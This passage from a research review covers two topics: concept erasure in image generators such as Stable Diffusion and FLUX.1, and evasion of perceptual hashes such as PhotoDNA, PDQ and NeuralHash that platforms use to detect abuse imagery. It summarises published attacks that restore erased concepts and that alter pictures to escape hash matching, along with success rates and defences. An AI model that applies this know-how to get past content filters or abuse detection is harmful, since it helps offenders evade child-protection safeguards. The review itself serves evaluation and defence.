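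Another common measure is the CLIP score. The CLIP model places pictures and text in the same numerical space, and the score measures how close a picture is to a description. After erasure, researchers want a low score for the erased concept and a high score for other prompts. The two measures can rank methods differently. In Lu and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent had the second-best classifier result of the seven methods but the worst CLIP score for the erased concept.

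Researchers usually check general quality by generating pictures from everyday captions and calculating the CLIP score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of a set of generated pictures are from those of a reference set. Erasure scores are hard to interpret without these checks. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), SAeUron achieved an erasure rate of 100%, but the average CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method had an erasure rate of 96.83% and kept a CLIP score of 24.57.

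Some papers combine erasure and the preservation of other concepts into one score. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the share of pictures in which the erased concept is absent and the accuracy on surrounding concepts. If a model never draws the erased concept but gets only 20% of the others right, its harmonic mean is 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. Similarly named scores can also run in opposite directions. Kim and Qi's "Erasure Success Rate" counts pictures that still show the concept, so a lower rate means more success, whereas the erasure rate in the SAeUron comparison rises with success.

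None of these scores can distinguish avoidance from removal if all the test prompts simply name the concept. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) adds resistance to recovery as a third criterion, alongside erasure and preservation. Shared tests make comparisons easier. Lee and colleagues use UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that pairs each of 60 painting styles with 20 kinds of object, and *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a common framework for such evaluations.

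### Which models the research covers

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, was the most widely used model in earlier erasure studies, according to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). It remains a common baseline, but work from 2026 also covers newer models. Xiahou and colleagues tested SDXL and its faster version, SDXL-Turbo, which still use a U-Net. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kumar and colleagues include both of these families and Infinity, an autoregressive model that builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise.

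Older methods do not always carry over directly, because many fine-tuning objectives depend on a particular architecture. To compare methods on FLUX.1, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) had to use adapted versions of ESD, UCE and concept ablation. FLUX.1 uses flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise, so the noise estimates in ESD's formula must be replaced with another quantity. All these models have open weights, which outside researchers need in order to edit them, so this literature largely omits closed commercial generators.

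## Evasion: the same picture with a different hash

Cropping or rotating a picture can move its hash past the match threshold by accident. In evasion, someone chooses a change for that effect and keeps it small enough that people still see the same picture. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), write the adversary's task as an optimisation problem. Given a listed picture x, find a picture x′ that makes

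v(x, x′) as small as possible, while d(h(x), h(x′)) > T

- h is the hash function and d is the distance between two hashes.
- T is the match threshold.
- v measures how different the two pictures look, usually from the size of the changes to their pixels.

This condition involves only one listed hash. The altered picture could still match another entry by chance, so evasion requires a distance above T from every hash on the list. Jain and colleagues found that such matches were rare at reasonable thresholds. With a list of 500,000 pictures and a very loose PDQ threshold of 90, they caught 23.3% of the altered pictures.

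A hash function can handle ordinary edits well and still be easy to evade, so researchers test the two separately. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) first measured how well PhotoDNA and PDQ matched pictures after ordinary cropping. When cropping removed 70% or 80% of the picture, PDQ matched 99% of the copies and PhotoDNA matched 43%. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* had found PDQ poor at recognising cropped pictures, but it used a threshold of 30, whereas *Squint Hard Enough* used 90.

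Prokos and colleagues' PhotoDNA threshold of 1,800 is close to the 150 to 175 that Steinebach recommends, once the different scales are taken into account. They add up the differences across the hash's 144 numbers, so 1,800 means an average difference of 12.5 per number. Despite the similar thresholds, Steinebach's PhotoDNA tests matched over 99% of heavily compressed copies, whereas Prokos and colleagues matched fewer than half of theirs.

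### A slope to follow

A perceptual hash has to tolerate harmless edits, so it must change gradually as the picture changes. Jain and colleagues suspect that this makes perceptual hashes inherently vulnerable. If a small change to the picture moves its hash slightly further from the original hash, the adversary learns which direction to keep changing the picture in.

The sixteen-bit toy hash, which compares each cell with an average of 110, shows why small changes can be enough. The cell with a grey value of 108 needs to be only 3 points lighter for its bit to change, while the darkest cell, at 20, would need to be 91 points lighter. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance in PDQ. A few of the wave patterns it measures carry most of the picture's content, and most of the others have values close to the cut-off that decides whether a bit is 0 or 1.

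An adversary with white-box access can calculate the slope from the hash function. One with black-box access has to estimate it by submitting many slightly different pictures and comparing the results, so the main difficulty is the number of queries required. Image generators also respond gradually to their inputs, so someone trying to recover an erased concept may have a slope to follow too.

### Attacks on open hashes, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

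Jain and colleagues tested PDQ, two versions of pHash and two simpler hash functions. They assumed the black-box access that client-side scanning would give an adversary, who could run the function on their own device as many times as they wanted. More than 99.9% of the pictures no longer matched after alteration, and the team describes most of the changes as imperceptible. Their university, Imperial College London, also reported that they had extended the results to hashes learned by neural networks.

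The researchers considered several remedies. A platform could add altered copies to its list. But when the researchers altered each of 100 pictures 50 times, the versions of a picture typically differed from one another by about the match threshold, so listing one version would not reliably catch another. A platform could also loosen the threshold. The researchers estimated that a PDQ threshold of 90 would wrongly flag about 1.6 billion of the 4.5 billion pictures that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017, and they could still evade PDQ at that threshold.

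Apple's plan to put NeuralHash on users' devices prompted *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* and a shorter paper from the same group, *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash* (2022). For the shorter paper, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac, which gave them white-box access. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 test pictures, with differences that people could barely see. When they limited themselves to a few pixels, they still changed 98.2% of the hashes, altering an average of 21.5 pixels per picture. However, they counted an attack as successful once a single bit of the hash changed, which is enough to evade a system that requires identical hashes but not one that allows a small distance between them. They add that larger changes to the hash would be easy to force.

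Prokos and colleagues tested PhotoDNA with a copy of the software that appeared online in 2021. For evasion, they assumed an adversary who cannot see hashes and learns only whether two pictures match. In less than an hour on a desktop computer, they altered a photograph of a boat until its hash distance from the original exceeded their threshold of 1,800. Another version had a distance above 4,000, and the boat was still clear. This shows that the attack is possible, but one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate. Most of the paper concerns forcing false matches.

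The most serious results for PhotoDNA appeared in March 2026, when *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. Prokos and colleagues had estimated PhotoDNA's slope because they believed that nobody could calculate it directly. Deryck and colleagues found that the function is differentiable and piecewise linear, so the hash changes in proportion to any small enough change in the image. An adversary with the description can therefore calculate the slope.

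The team's attacks succeeded at or near 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. The pictures that evaded detection looked the same as the originals. The same weaknesses let the team construct exact collisions and recover rough shapes from a hash. The team told Microsoft about their findings, and CyberInsider reports that the company confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

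Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illicit content. This is a fair conclusion about an adversary who knows the hash function and is willing to alter every file, but it doesn't follow for people who repost files unchanged.

Attacks may also need less human expertise in future. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) used language models to search automatically for programs that force false matches on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

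### Why one study found the same hashes robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a black-box attack will always succeed if the adversary can make unlimited queries and damage the picture as much as necessary, so they allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture and kept the typical change to a pixel below a tenth of its full range. They tested several attacks on 100 pictures, and the table gives the best result for each hash.

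| Study | Hash | Adversary's access | Change that counted as evasion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ and four others | Unlimited hashes | Distance above the threshold (30 to 90 bits for PDQ) | Over 99.9% |
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | NeuralHash | White-box | 1 of 96 bits | 100% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Match or no match | Average difference above 12.5 per number | One example |
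| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | White-box | Hash far from the original's | Close or equal to 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | Up to 5,000 hashes | 77 of 256 bits | 1% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | Up to 5,000 hashes | 29 of 96 bits | 28% |
| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Up to 5,000 hashes | 346 of 1,152 bits | 92% |

The number of queries explains much of the difference for PDQ. Madden and colleagues calculate that Jain and colleagues' attack would succeed on 73% of pictures under the same limits on distortion and distance, but with up to 8 million queries, 1,600 times their own limit of 5,000. That limit came from the slow speed of their copies of the hash functions, they explain, rather than from observing real adversaries.

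Madden and colleagues also used a demanding definition of success. They would count a picture that differs from the original in 50 bits as a failed attack, even though it would get past a PDQ check at the suggested threshold of 30. They set a higher threshold because most pairs of different pictures are at least that far apart, but an adversary only needs to cross the threshold that a platform uses.

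The PhotoDNA result does not fit the paper's claim that all three functions are notably robust, but the measure of distance may exaggerate the weakness. PhotoDNA's hash is a list of numbers, and Madden and colleagues counted how many of its bits changed. When a number goes from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change, but the Euclidean distance hardly moves. Some of the 92% might therefore still match on a platform that uses Euclidean distance.

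They left out white-box attacks because companies keep the hash functions secret. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters by attacking eight neural-network hash functions, with several limits on how much an attack could change the picture. On average, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time and black-box attacks 20.6%. For NeuralHash, the rates were 100% and 35.2%.

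So these studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Someone who can query a system only a few thousand times will often fail, at least against PDQ and NeuralHash, while someone with a copy of the function will usually succeed. Querying a real platform is also risky for an offender, because every test is an upload, and a match can get the account closed or reported to the police. With a copy of the function, the offender can test pictures in private.

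### Why secrecy failed for PhotoDNA

Microsoft and NCMEC make organisations sign a confidentiality agreement before they receive PhotoDNA. According to Prokos and colleagues, the terms of Microsoft's cloud service also restrict access to the algorithm, the hash lists and the scan results. Dolhansky and Ferrer, whom Jain and colleagues cite, studied forced matches and concluded that hash functions should remain secret, but Prokos and colleagues regard secrecy as a brittle way to protect a security system.

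PhotoDNA's history supports Prokos and colleagues. More than 70 companies use it, so many organisations had to keep the secret. In 2021 a copy of the software appeared online and a researcher published a description of how it supposedly worked. Five years later, Deryck and colleagues supplied the mathematics. Microsoft cannot make any of this secret again. Replacing the function would mean computing new hashes from the original images and updating the software of every company that uses the lists.

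Secrecy also did not make PhotoDNA stronger than its competitor PDQ, whose design has been public since 2019. Prokos and colleagues found PDQ somewhat harder to force into a false match. Nor does a secret design protect against an attacker who can make enough queries. Jain and colleagues expect their attack to work even on a version of PDQ that measures a secret set of wave patterns, because the attack uses only the hashes.

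Limiting what an adversary can learn from queries is more promising. A platform that matches pictures on its own servers doesn't have to return hashes or reveal which uploads matched. Madden and colleagues propose making the hashes less informative by flipping 10% of their bits at random. This cut the success rate of their best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But flipping 10% of a PDQ hash changes about 26 bits, which is most of the 30 that a threshold of 30 allows, before anyone has edited the picture. A platform would then miss more ordinary copies or have to loosen the threshold.

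### Training a hash function that comes with a guarantee

A hash function that resists every known attack can still fail against a better one. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains neural networks whose resistance can be proved. For a given picture, the proof guarantees that no change below a stated size can move the hash past the threshold. The network learns to imitate an existing hash function, such as PhotoDNA, and training also penalizes it based on the furthest that any permitted change could move each hash.

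Yang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For a network imitating PhotoDNA, they proved that changing pixel values by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale could not evade a match on any of the photographs. For a network trained only against examples of attacks, they could prove this for 0.01% of the photographs. On ordinary edits, CertPHash averaged 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash.

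The guarantee against engineered collisions is much narrower. Yang and colleagues obtained a rate of 95% on small images of handwritten digits, but the calculation was too demanding for the larger network they used on photographs.

The certificate against evasion covers only changes up to the stated size. Yang and colleagues tried attacks beyond that limit, and only 1% succeeded, compared with 89% against a network without the special training. Sun and colleagues allowed much larger changes and evaded CertPHash about 94% of the time with white-box access. This does not contradict the proof, but it shows that an adversary with such access can usually evade matching by accepting some visible damage.

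Sun and colleagues also found a more basic problem, which is that CertPHash matches unrelated pictures. In their tests, the version that imitates PDQ matched every unrelated pair, and the version that imitates PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of them. At the 5.9% rate, if matches were independent, an innocent upload would have a 46% chance of matching at least one entry on a list of ten pictures.

Jiang and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the PDQ version. Many of PDQ's bits take the same value for most pictures, so they do little to tell pictures apart. Three researchers worked on both critiques, so the two are not fully independent. Jiang and colleagues propose a different repair for PDQ and pHash, which spreads the picture's content more evenly across the bits. It reduced the number of bits that attacks could flip by up to 71%, but they did not report how often altered pictures still escaped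 a match.

### DualShield and the picture that offenders already have

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed DualShield, which adds protection to an existing hash function without retraining it. When a platform compares an upload with a listed picture, one half of the system adds slight random noise to both pictures, hashes them, repeats this many times and accepts the most common answer. This technique, called randomised smoothing, makes the decision less sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes. It also certifies that the decision will not change, but only for changes far smaller than those the team used in its attacks.

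The other half makes small changes to the picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably. The owner publishes only the changed version, so an adversary who downloads it starts from a picture that is already harder to disguise.

| Protection | White-box attacks that succeed | Black-box attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
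| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

These figures are averages over the eight hash functions and three limits on the size of the attack. The full system was most effective against small changes. At the largest limit, 30.8% of white-box attacks still succeeded, although the pictures were visibly worse. Protection can also make copies with ordinary edits harder to recognise. For one hash function, the share of edited copies that escaped a match rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mostly because of cropping and rotation.

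Hardening suits a photographer or news agency that controls the first publication of a picture. But a child-protection body lists an abuse image only after finding it, when offenders already have the unaltered file and can start from it. The relevant row of the table for known CSAM is therefore "smoothing only", which stops slightly more than half of white-box attacks and makes little difference to black-box ones.

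Even smoothing would be difficult to add to the present system. DualShield adds fresh noise to the listed picture for every comparison, so it needs the picture itself, but platforms that subscribe to a list receive only hashes. A body such as the IWF could compute hashes from many noisy copies in advance, perhaps in the secure environment where safety companies already process its images. That design, which Sun and colleagues did not test, would require longer lists and more comparisons per upload. They also tested only neural networks that imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, so the benefit for the actual functions, the two that platforms use most, is unknown.

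## Recovery: getting an erased concept back

Someone can recover an erased concept by giving the model a different text input, giving it visual input instead of text, or training its weights further. The first two methods leave the weights unchanged, though most studies of them used white-box access to find an input that works. Further training requires the weights themselves or a paid service that adapts them.

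With any of these methods, information about the concept can come from outside the model. If a tester gives a model half a photograph of a church and the model draws the other half, part of the church came from the tester. A recovered picture is therefore weak evidence that the model kept the concept, unless the study also checks how much the model contributed.

### A learned word for an erased object

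In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested all seven erasure methods published for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. They assumed an adversary who has the model's weights but does not change them, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find a few example pictures online and has moderate computing power.

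A text-to-image model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers. The team searched for a new list that would make the erased model produce pictures like the examples, then used it in prompts like an ordinary word. The new list need not correspond to any word in a dictionary.

The main test covered ten kinds of object, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. A classifier recognised the right object in 77.9% of the unedited model's pictures. After erasure, ordinary prompts produced the object in about 10% of pictures, averaged over the seven methods. With learned words, the average rose to about 58%. For ESD, the rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1%.

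Two of the seven methods, both of which steer the model during generation, had not worked well to begin with. The object still appeared in 23.0% and 28.6% of their pictures from ordinary prompts, and learned words raised both rates to roughly the unedited model's level. The results also varied by object. Forget-Me-Not, which reduces the model's attention to the concept's name, produced no recognisable churches or springer spaniels even with learned words, but parachutes came back in 93.4% of pictures. For artists' styles, 50 people compared pictures with genuine works and rated the recovered imitations as closer to the artist than the unedited model's own.

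A learned word might teach the model something new instead of recovering an erased concept. If so, it would work equally well for concepts the model never had. Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. They tried learned words for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data, and they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. In both tests, learned words worked much worse for the missing concepts. This supports their conclusion that the erasure methods acted more like filters on the input, and that the concepts were still in the models and could be reached through new words.

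### Several tests on the same models

Pham and colleagues used one kind of test, so a developer could respond by defending against that kind. Lu and colleagues applied several tests to each of seven erasure methods, all of which had looked successful with ordinary prompts. Two of the methods are designed to resist recovery to some extent. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's for inputs that still bring the concept back. STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and then fine-tunes the model against them.

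The team tried to recover each erased concept in five ways:

- They learned a new word for the concept, as Pham and colleagues had done.
- They searched for an altered prompt that would produce it.
- They masked part of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill the gap.
- They let the unedited model begin a picture and the erased model finish it.
- They added extra random noise while the picture formed, and kept the best of several attempts.

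The first four columns of figures in the table give the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on pictures of other concepts, where higher is better. For each partly made picture, the unedited model had completed 10 of the 50 steps.

| Erasure method | Learned word | Searched prompt | Partly made picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
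|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, prompt-reading layers | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other layers | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

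The three methods that best resisted learned words also did the most damage to other concepts. UCE kept 75.0% accuracy on unrelated concepts, but the erased concept reappeared in 71.2% of pictures. With STEREO it reappeared in only 6.3%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to barely half. The trade-off is somewhat irregular, since the task-vector method resisted learned words as well as STEREO did and stayed more accurate on unrelated concepts.

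Success on one test did not reliably predict success on the others. With RECE, searched prompts recovered the concept in 7.2% of pictures, but learned words recovered it in 58.2%. STEREO was among the best on every text-based test, but its rate rose to 21.2% when it finished a picture that the unedited model had started. The rate was only 3.2% when the unedited model had done 5 of the 50 steps, so the additional steps made a large difference.

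Outside information is also most obviously a problem with the partly made pictures, because the unedited model may have settled much of the composition by the tenth step. Gradient ascent offers a rough check. Starting from the same partly made pictures, the model erased with this method produced the concept only 3.2% of the time, so an unfinished picture was not enough by itself. But this model also did badly on unrelated concepts, so some of its resistance may come from general damage rather than clean removal.

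Filling in a masked picture gave less decisive results. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the erased models' completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model, but it examined the whole picture, most of which the testers had supplied. A score for the masked area alone is more useful, and by that score STEREO's completions resembled the concept least. The model erased with the task-vector method, which had resisted learned words, still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

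Learned words were the most effective test overall, but other tests succeeded on some pictures where learned words failed. Extra noise, for example, brought back a church that neither a learned word nor a searched prompt had recovered. Lu and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a range of tests instead of relying on resistance to adversarial text.

### Recovering a picture without a prompt

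An erased model might not produce the concept from any text input because the link between words and pictures is broken, even though it can still make the pictures. Researchers can test for this by running the generation process backwards, starting from an existing picture of the concept and looking for the random noise from which the erased model would produce it.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine erasure methods and six concepts, including Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The researchers had full access to each model and supplied a caption with each picture. The erased models could reproduce the pictures closely.

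A close copy proves little if it needs very strange noise that the model would never draw by chance. The team therefore measured how unusual the noise was:

relative distance = D(erased concept) / D(ordinary pictures)

Here D measures how far the noise found for a set of pictures departs from the random noise the model normally starts from. A ratio of 1 means that the noise for pictures of the erased concept departs no further than the noise for ordinary photographs. If a model had really lost a concept, the ratio should be high, and the team gives an example where it is 43. The highest ratio they measured was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. They also found that many different starting noises could lead to the same picture, which makes it harder for a developer to block them all.

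Even so, the testers supplied the picture, and a flexible enough search might force almost any network to reproduce it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TINA+* that this can happen by running the process backwards through an untrained network with random weights. A standard technique still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48% of cases, and the team's own earlier technique did so in 60%. A successful reconstruction therefore does not prove that a model has kept the concept.

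The revised test penalises search paths on which the overall strength of the signal collapses. This strength changes predictably when noise gradually turns into a picture, but it collapsed on the false paths through the untrained network. With the penalty, the rate for the untrained network fell to 0%.

The erased models failed this stricter test. Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods, though not every method on every concept, and used no text. Averaged over eight methods, Van Gogh's style returned in 66.8% of cases. *VisualErase* reports that the unedited model scores 76% in the same test, so erasure had made only a modest difference. Objects returned more often, with averages ranging from 75% for tench, a fish, to 89.5% for churches. The result also held for PixArt, a transformer-based generator. There, ESD stopped parachutes from appearing with ordinary prompts, but the test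 recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

A network with random weights is a weak control, though. A capable model trained without any Van Gogh paintings would be a better one, because a general ability to render paint and colour might be enough to reconstruct one of his pictures. This leaves some doubt about how much of the 66.8% comes from knowledge of Van Gogh in particular.

The percentages also make the practical threat look larger than it is. The tester needs a picture of the concept and gets back roughly the same picture, so the method does not by itself provide new images on request. It is mainly a way to examine what a model has kept, and its results are evidence against any claim that these erasure methods destroy a concept.

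### Further training

Pham and colleagues did not let their hypothetical adversary change the model's weights, because they considered it trivial to restore a concept by training the model on enough example pictures. Liu and Zhang (2025), cited in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), later found that even light further training could bring back erased behaviour.

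Retraining a model on an erased concept is a poor test of whether the concept was really gone, since retraining can teach a model something completely new. Fine-tuning on images unrelated to the concept is a better test. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased on seemingly unrelated images and found that the erased concepts could return, which they call concept resurgence. The training data did not supply the concepts, so the models must have kept at least part of them.

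Resurgence can also happen without an adversary. People routinely fine-tune open-weight models to add a character or improve a style, and developers update their own models in small steps because training from scratch is expensive. Any of these changes could unintentionally weaken an earlier erasure. A developer who keeps the weights private can retest the erasure after every update, but one who releases them has no control over later training and may never learn what it changed.

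### Training the erasure against attacks

Newer methods account for recovery attempts during erasure. AdvUnlearn (2024) borrows from adversarial training, in which a model is trained on examples designed to make it fail. AdvUnlearn searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model not to respond to them. STEREO uses a similar search in its first stage.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that such training can still be too narrow, because a concept covers many related words and phrases, and erasing one may leave the rest. Their method searches for a target near the centre of this group and trains the model away from it. To limit unintended damage to the model, it also discourages changes to the weights, and adjusts this restraint when it conflicts with the erasure. For a similar reason, *A Concept is More Than a Word* replaces the single keyword with varied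 descriptions of the concept, which improved resistance to three recovery attacks.

AEGIS improved protection but left it far from complete. Against AEGIS, the strongest of three prompt-based attacks recovered Van Gogh's style in 36% of cases and churches in 28%. The rate for Van Gogh's style was 48% against STEREO and 58% against AdvUnlearn. On the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rates against AEGIS rose to 40% for Van Gogh's style and 34% for churches.

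A method called Scissorhands matched or beat AEGIS against two of the three attacks that tried to recover the erased concept of churches. But its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which rises as image quality falls, was 68.0, compared with 16.7 for the unedited model and 19.1 for AEGIS.

Li and colleagues concentrate on text-based attacks, so their main results do not cover attacks that use partly generated images, inversion or further training. Lee and colleagues' results have the same limit, because they tested their text-encoder edit with three text-based attacks. Such tests can't show what the unedited image-generating network still contains.

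*VisualErase*, published in October 2026, trains on pictures instead of words. To erase Van Gogh's style, it uses image editing to turn each picture in his style into a realistic version of the same scene. It then trains the model to denoise noisy copies of the original toward the realistic version.

The arithmetic is short. Let x be the original picture in the model's compressed form, x′ its realistic counterpart and n the added noise. The noisy picture is

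zₜ = a·x + s·n

where a and s set the amounts of picture and noise at step t. Normally, the network learns to estimate n, and removing n leaves x. *VisualErase* instead asks which estimate would leave x′, and the answer is

(zₜ − a·x′) / s = n + (a/s) · (x − x′)

The target is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. In effect, the network learns to treat whatever made the picture look like a Van Gogh as noise and remove it. It learns to do this with both a prompt and an empty prompt, while another loss term preserves its normal response to the realistic pictures.

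The table gives their results for Van Gogh's style. The attack columns show how often the style came back. A lower FID is better.

| Model | Strongest of five prompt attacks | Learned word | Backward reconstruction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 60% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| *VisualErase* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

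Such protection can be limited to certain kinds of attack. AdvUnlearn trained against prompt attacks and stopped almost all of them, but a learned word still recovered the style in 44% of cases. STEREO resisted both kinds of text input, but backward reconstruction succeeded in 46% of cases. Only *VisualErase* kept the recovery rate at zero against every attack, and its image quality stayed close to the unedited model's.

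Training with the empty prompt was essential. Backward reconstruction still succeeded in 66% of cases when the team trained only with prompts that described the pictures, but in 2% when they trained only with the empty prompt. The choice of layers also mattered. When the team changed only the tables that translate the prompt, the part that UCE edits, reconstruction still succeeded in 46% of cases. These experiments fit the idea that many earlier methods mostly broke the link between text and picture.

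They also reduce the doubt about the control in *TINA+*. The model trained with *VisualErase* is a capable image generator, yet it failed to reproduce Van Gogh's style in the test. General skill is evidently not always enough to reproduce a style this way, although this model had been specifically trained to avoid such pictures.

The zeros are not conclusive. The backward test used 50 pictures, and zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The same researchers largely developed both *TINA+* and *VisualErase*, so no independent group has yet tested the defence with a picture-based attack. The seven attacks did not include filling in a masked picture, finishing a partly made one or training the model further. STEREO also looked secure until Lu and colleagues tested it in a different way.

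Results for the same method can also vary greatly between studies. In the *VisualErase* comparison, no prompt attack recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO, whereas Li and colleagues report 48% recovery. For AdvUnlearn, the highest figure is 2% in *VisualErase* and 58% in Li and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues applied every method to the picture-making network, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer choosing a method could reach opposite conclusions depending on which paper they read.

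Measures of quality can be equally hard to compare. STEREO's FID was only slightly worse than the unedited model's, which suggests that the edit did little damage. But when Lu and colleagues prompted the edited model for specific objects and styles unrelated to the erased concept, it got only 52.8% of them right. A model can make attractive pictures from everyday captions even after losing the ability to generate many specific objects and styles.

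*VisualErase* also needs pictures of the concept, which is a drawback for the most serious uses. The Van Gogh experiment used 1,000 pairs made from 100 originals. Pictures in a painter's style are easy to collect, but developers can't lawfully collect pictures of child sexual abuse.

### Restoring internal features

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published an audit of the erased model's internal activity. They trained sparse autoencoders on the unedited model and used them to find features that responded less to a concept after erasure. While the erased model generated an image, they added about 30 of those features back into its activations at their original strength, without changing the weights or the prompt.

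The audit covered six erasure methods and thirteen concepts, and 67 of the method-concept combinations had enough successfully erased pictures to test. The team counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than when they added back randomly chosen features. They recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects such as cats, bicycles and trucks returned in 21 of 23 combinations, but art styles returned in only 5 of 19.

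The audit needs both the original and the erased model, so it suits a developer who wants to check an erasure before release. A negative result covers only the features and layers that the team tried, so it does not guarantee that the concept is gone. For example, with Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, a less selective signal restored brushwork that the chosen features had failed to restore.

The headline figure of 40 is probably too high. Shi and colleagues describe it as exploratory, because they had seen some test results before settling on parts of the method, and they counted the better of two ways of choosing layers. When they fixed everything in advance and made new pictures of cats with a model edited by UCE, the classifier recognised a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none of 48 for random features. The rate for the same combination in the original audit was 76%. The new result shows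 some effect, but it would not have met their 20-point standard.

The classifier also accepted some pictures that a person might not, such as cat fur without a cat, so three people judged a sample of the cat pictures. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the chosen features and 1 of 20 with random ones.

Outside information is a problem here too, because the added signal comes from the unedited model. That signal could produce the concept even when the prompt did not ask for it, so the erased model may have drawn a cat partly because the testers had added the signal for one. In a small trial on the newer FLUX.1, the chosen features barely outperformed random ones, with springer spaniels detected in 11 of 48 pictures versus 8 of 48. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of a concept the erased models had kept.

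## False matches and collateral damage

Evasion and recovery both let prohibited content through. False matches and collateral damage are the opposite errors, which affect permitted content.

False flags come from collisions, in which two visibly different pictures have matching hashes. Collisions can be natural, occurring by chance between unaltered pictures, or engineered by someone who alters a picture until its hash matches a chosen one. A company can estimate the rate of natural collisions by testing many pictures, but the number of engineered ones depends on how many people want to make them and how much they know about the system.

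### Natural collisions among photographs of faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for natural collisions in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, using a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose faces because both abuse images and the photographs on people's phones often contain them. When they couldn't tell whether two matching pictures were similar enough to count as the same, they didn't count the match as a collision.

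If NeuralHash's 96 bits were perfectly random, the first collision should appear after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures. That is far fewer than the 2⁹⁶ possible hashes because each new picture can match any earlier one, and 2⁴⁸ pictures form about 2⁹⁵ pairs. Among the faces, the first collision appeared after about 2¹⁶ (roughly 70,000) pictures.

| Hash and match threshold | Pictures hashed before the first false match | False matches in the collection | Similar pictures missed |
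|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | About 70,000 | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | About 131,000 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | About 25,000 | 32 | 17.8% |

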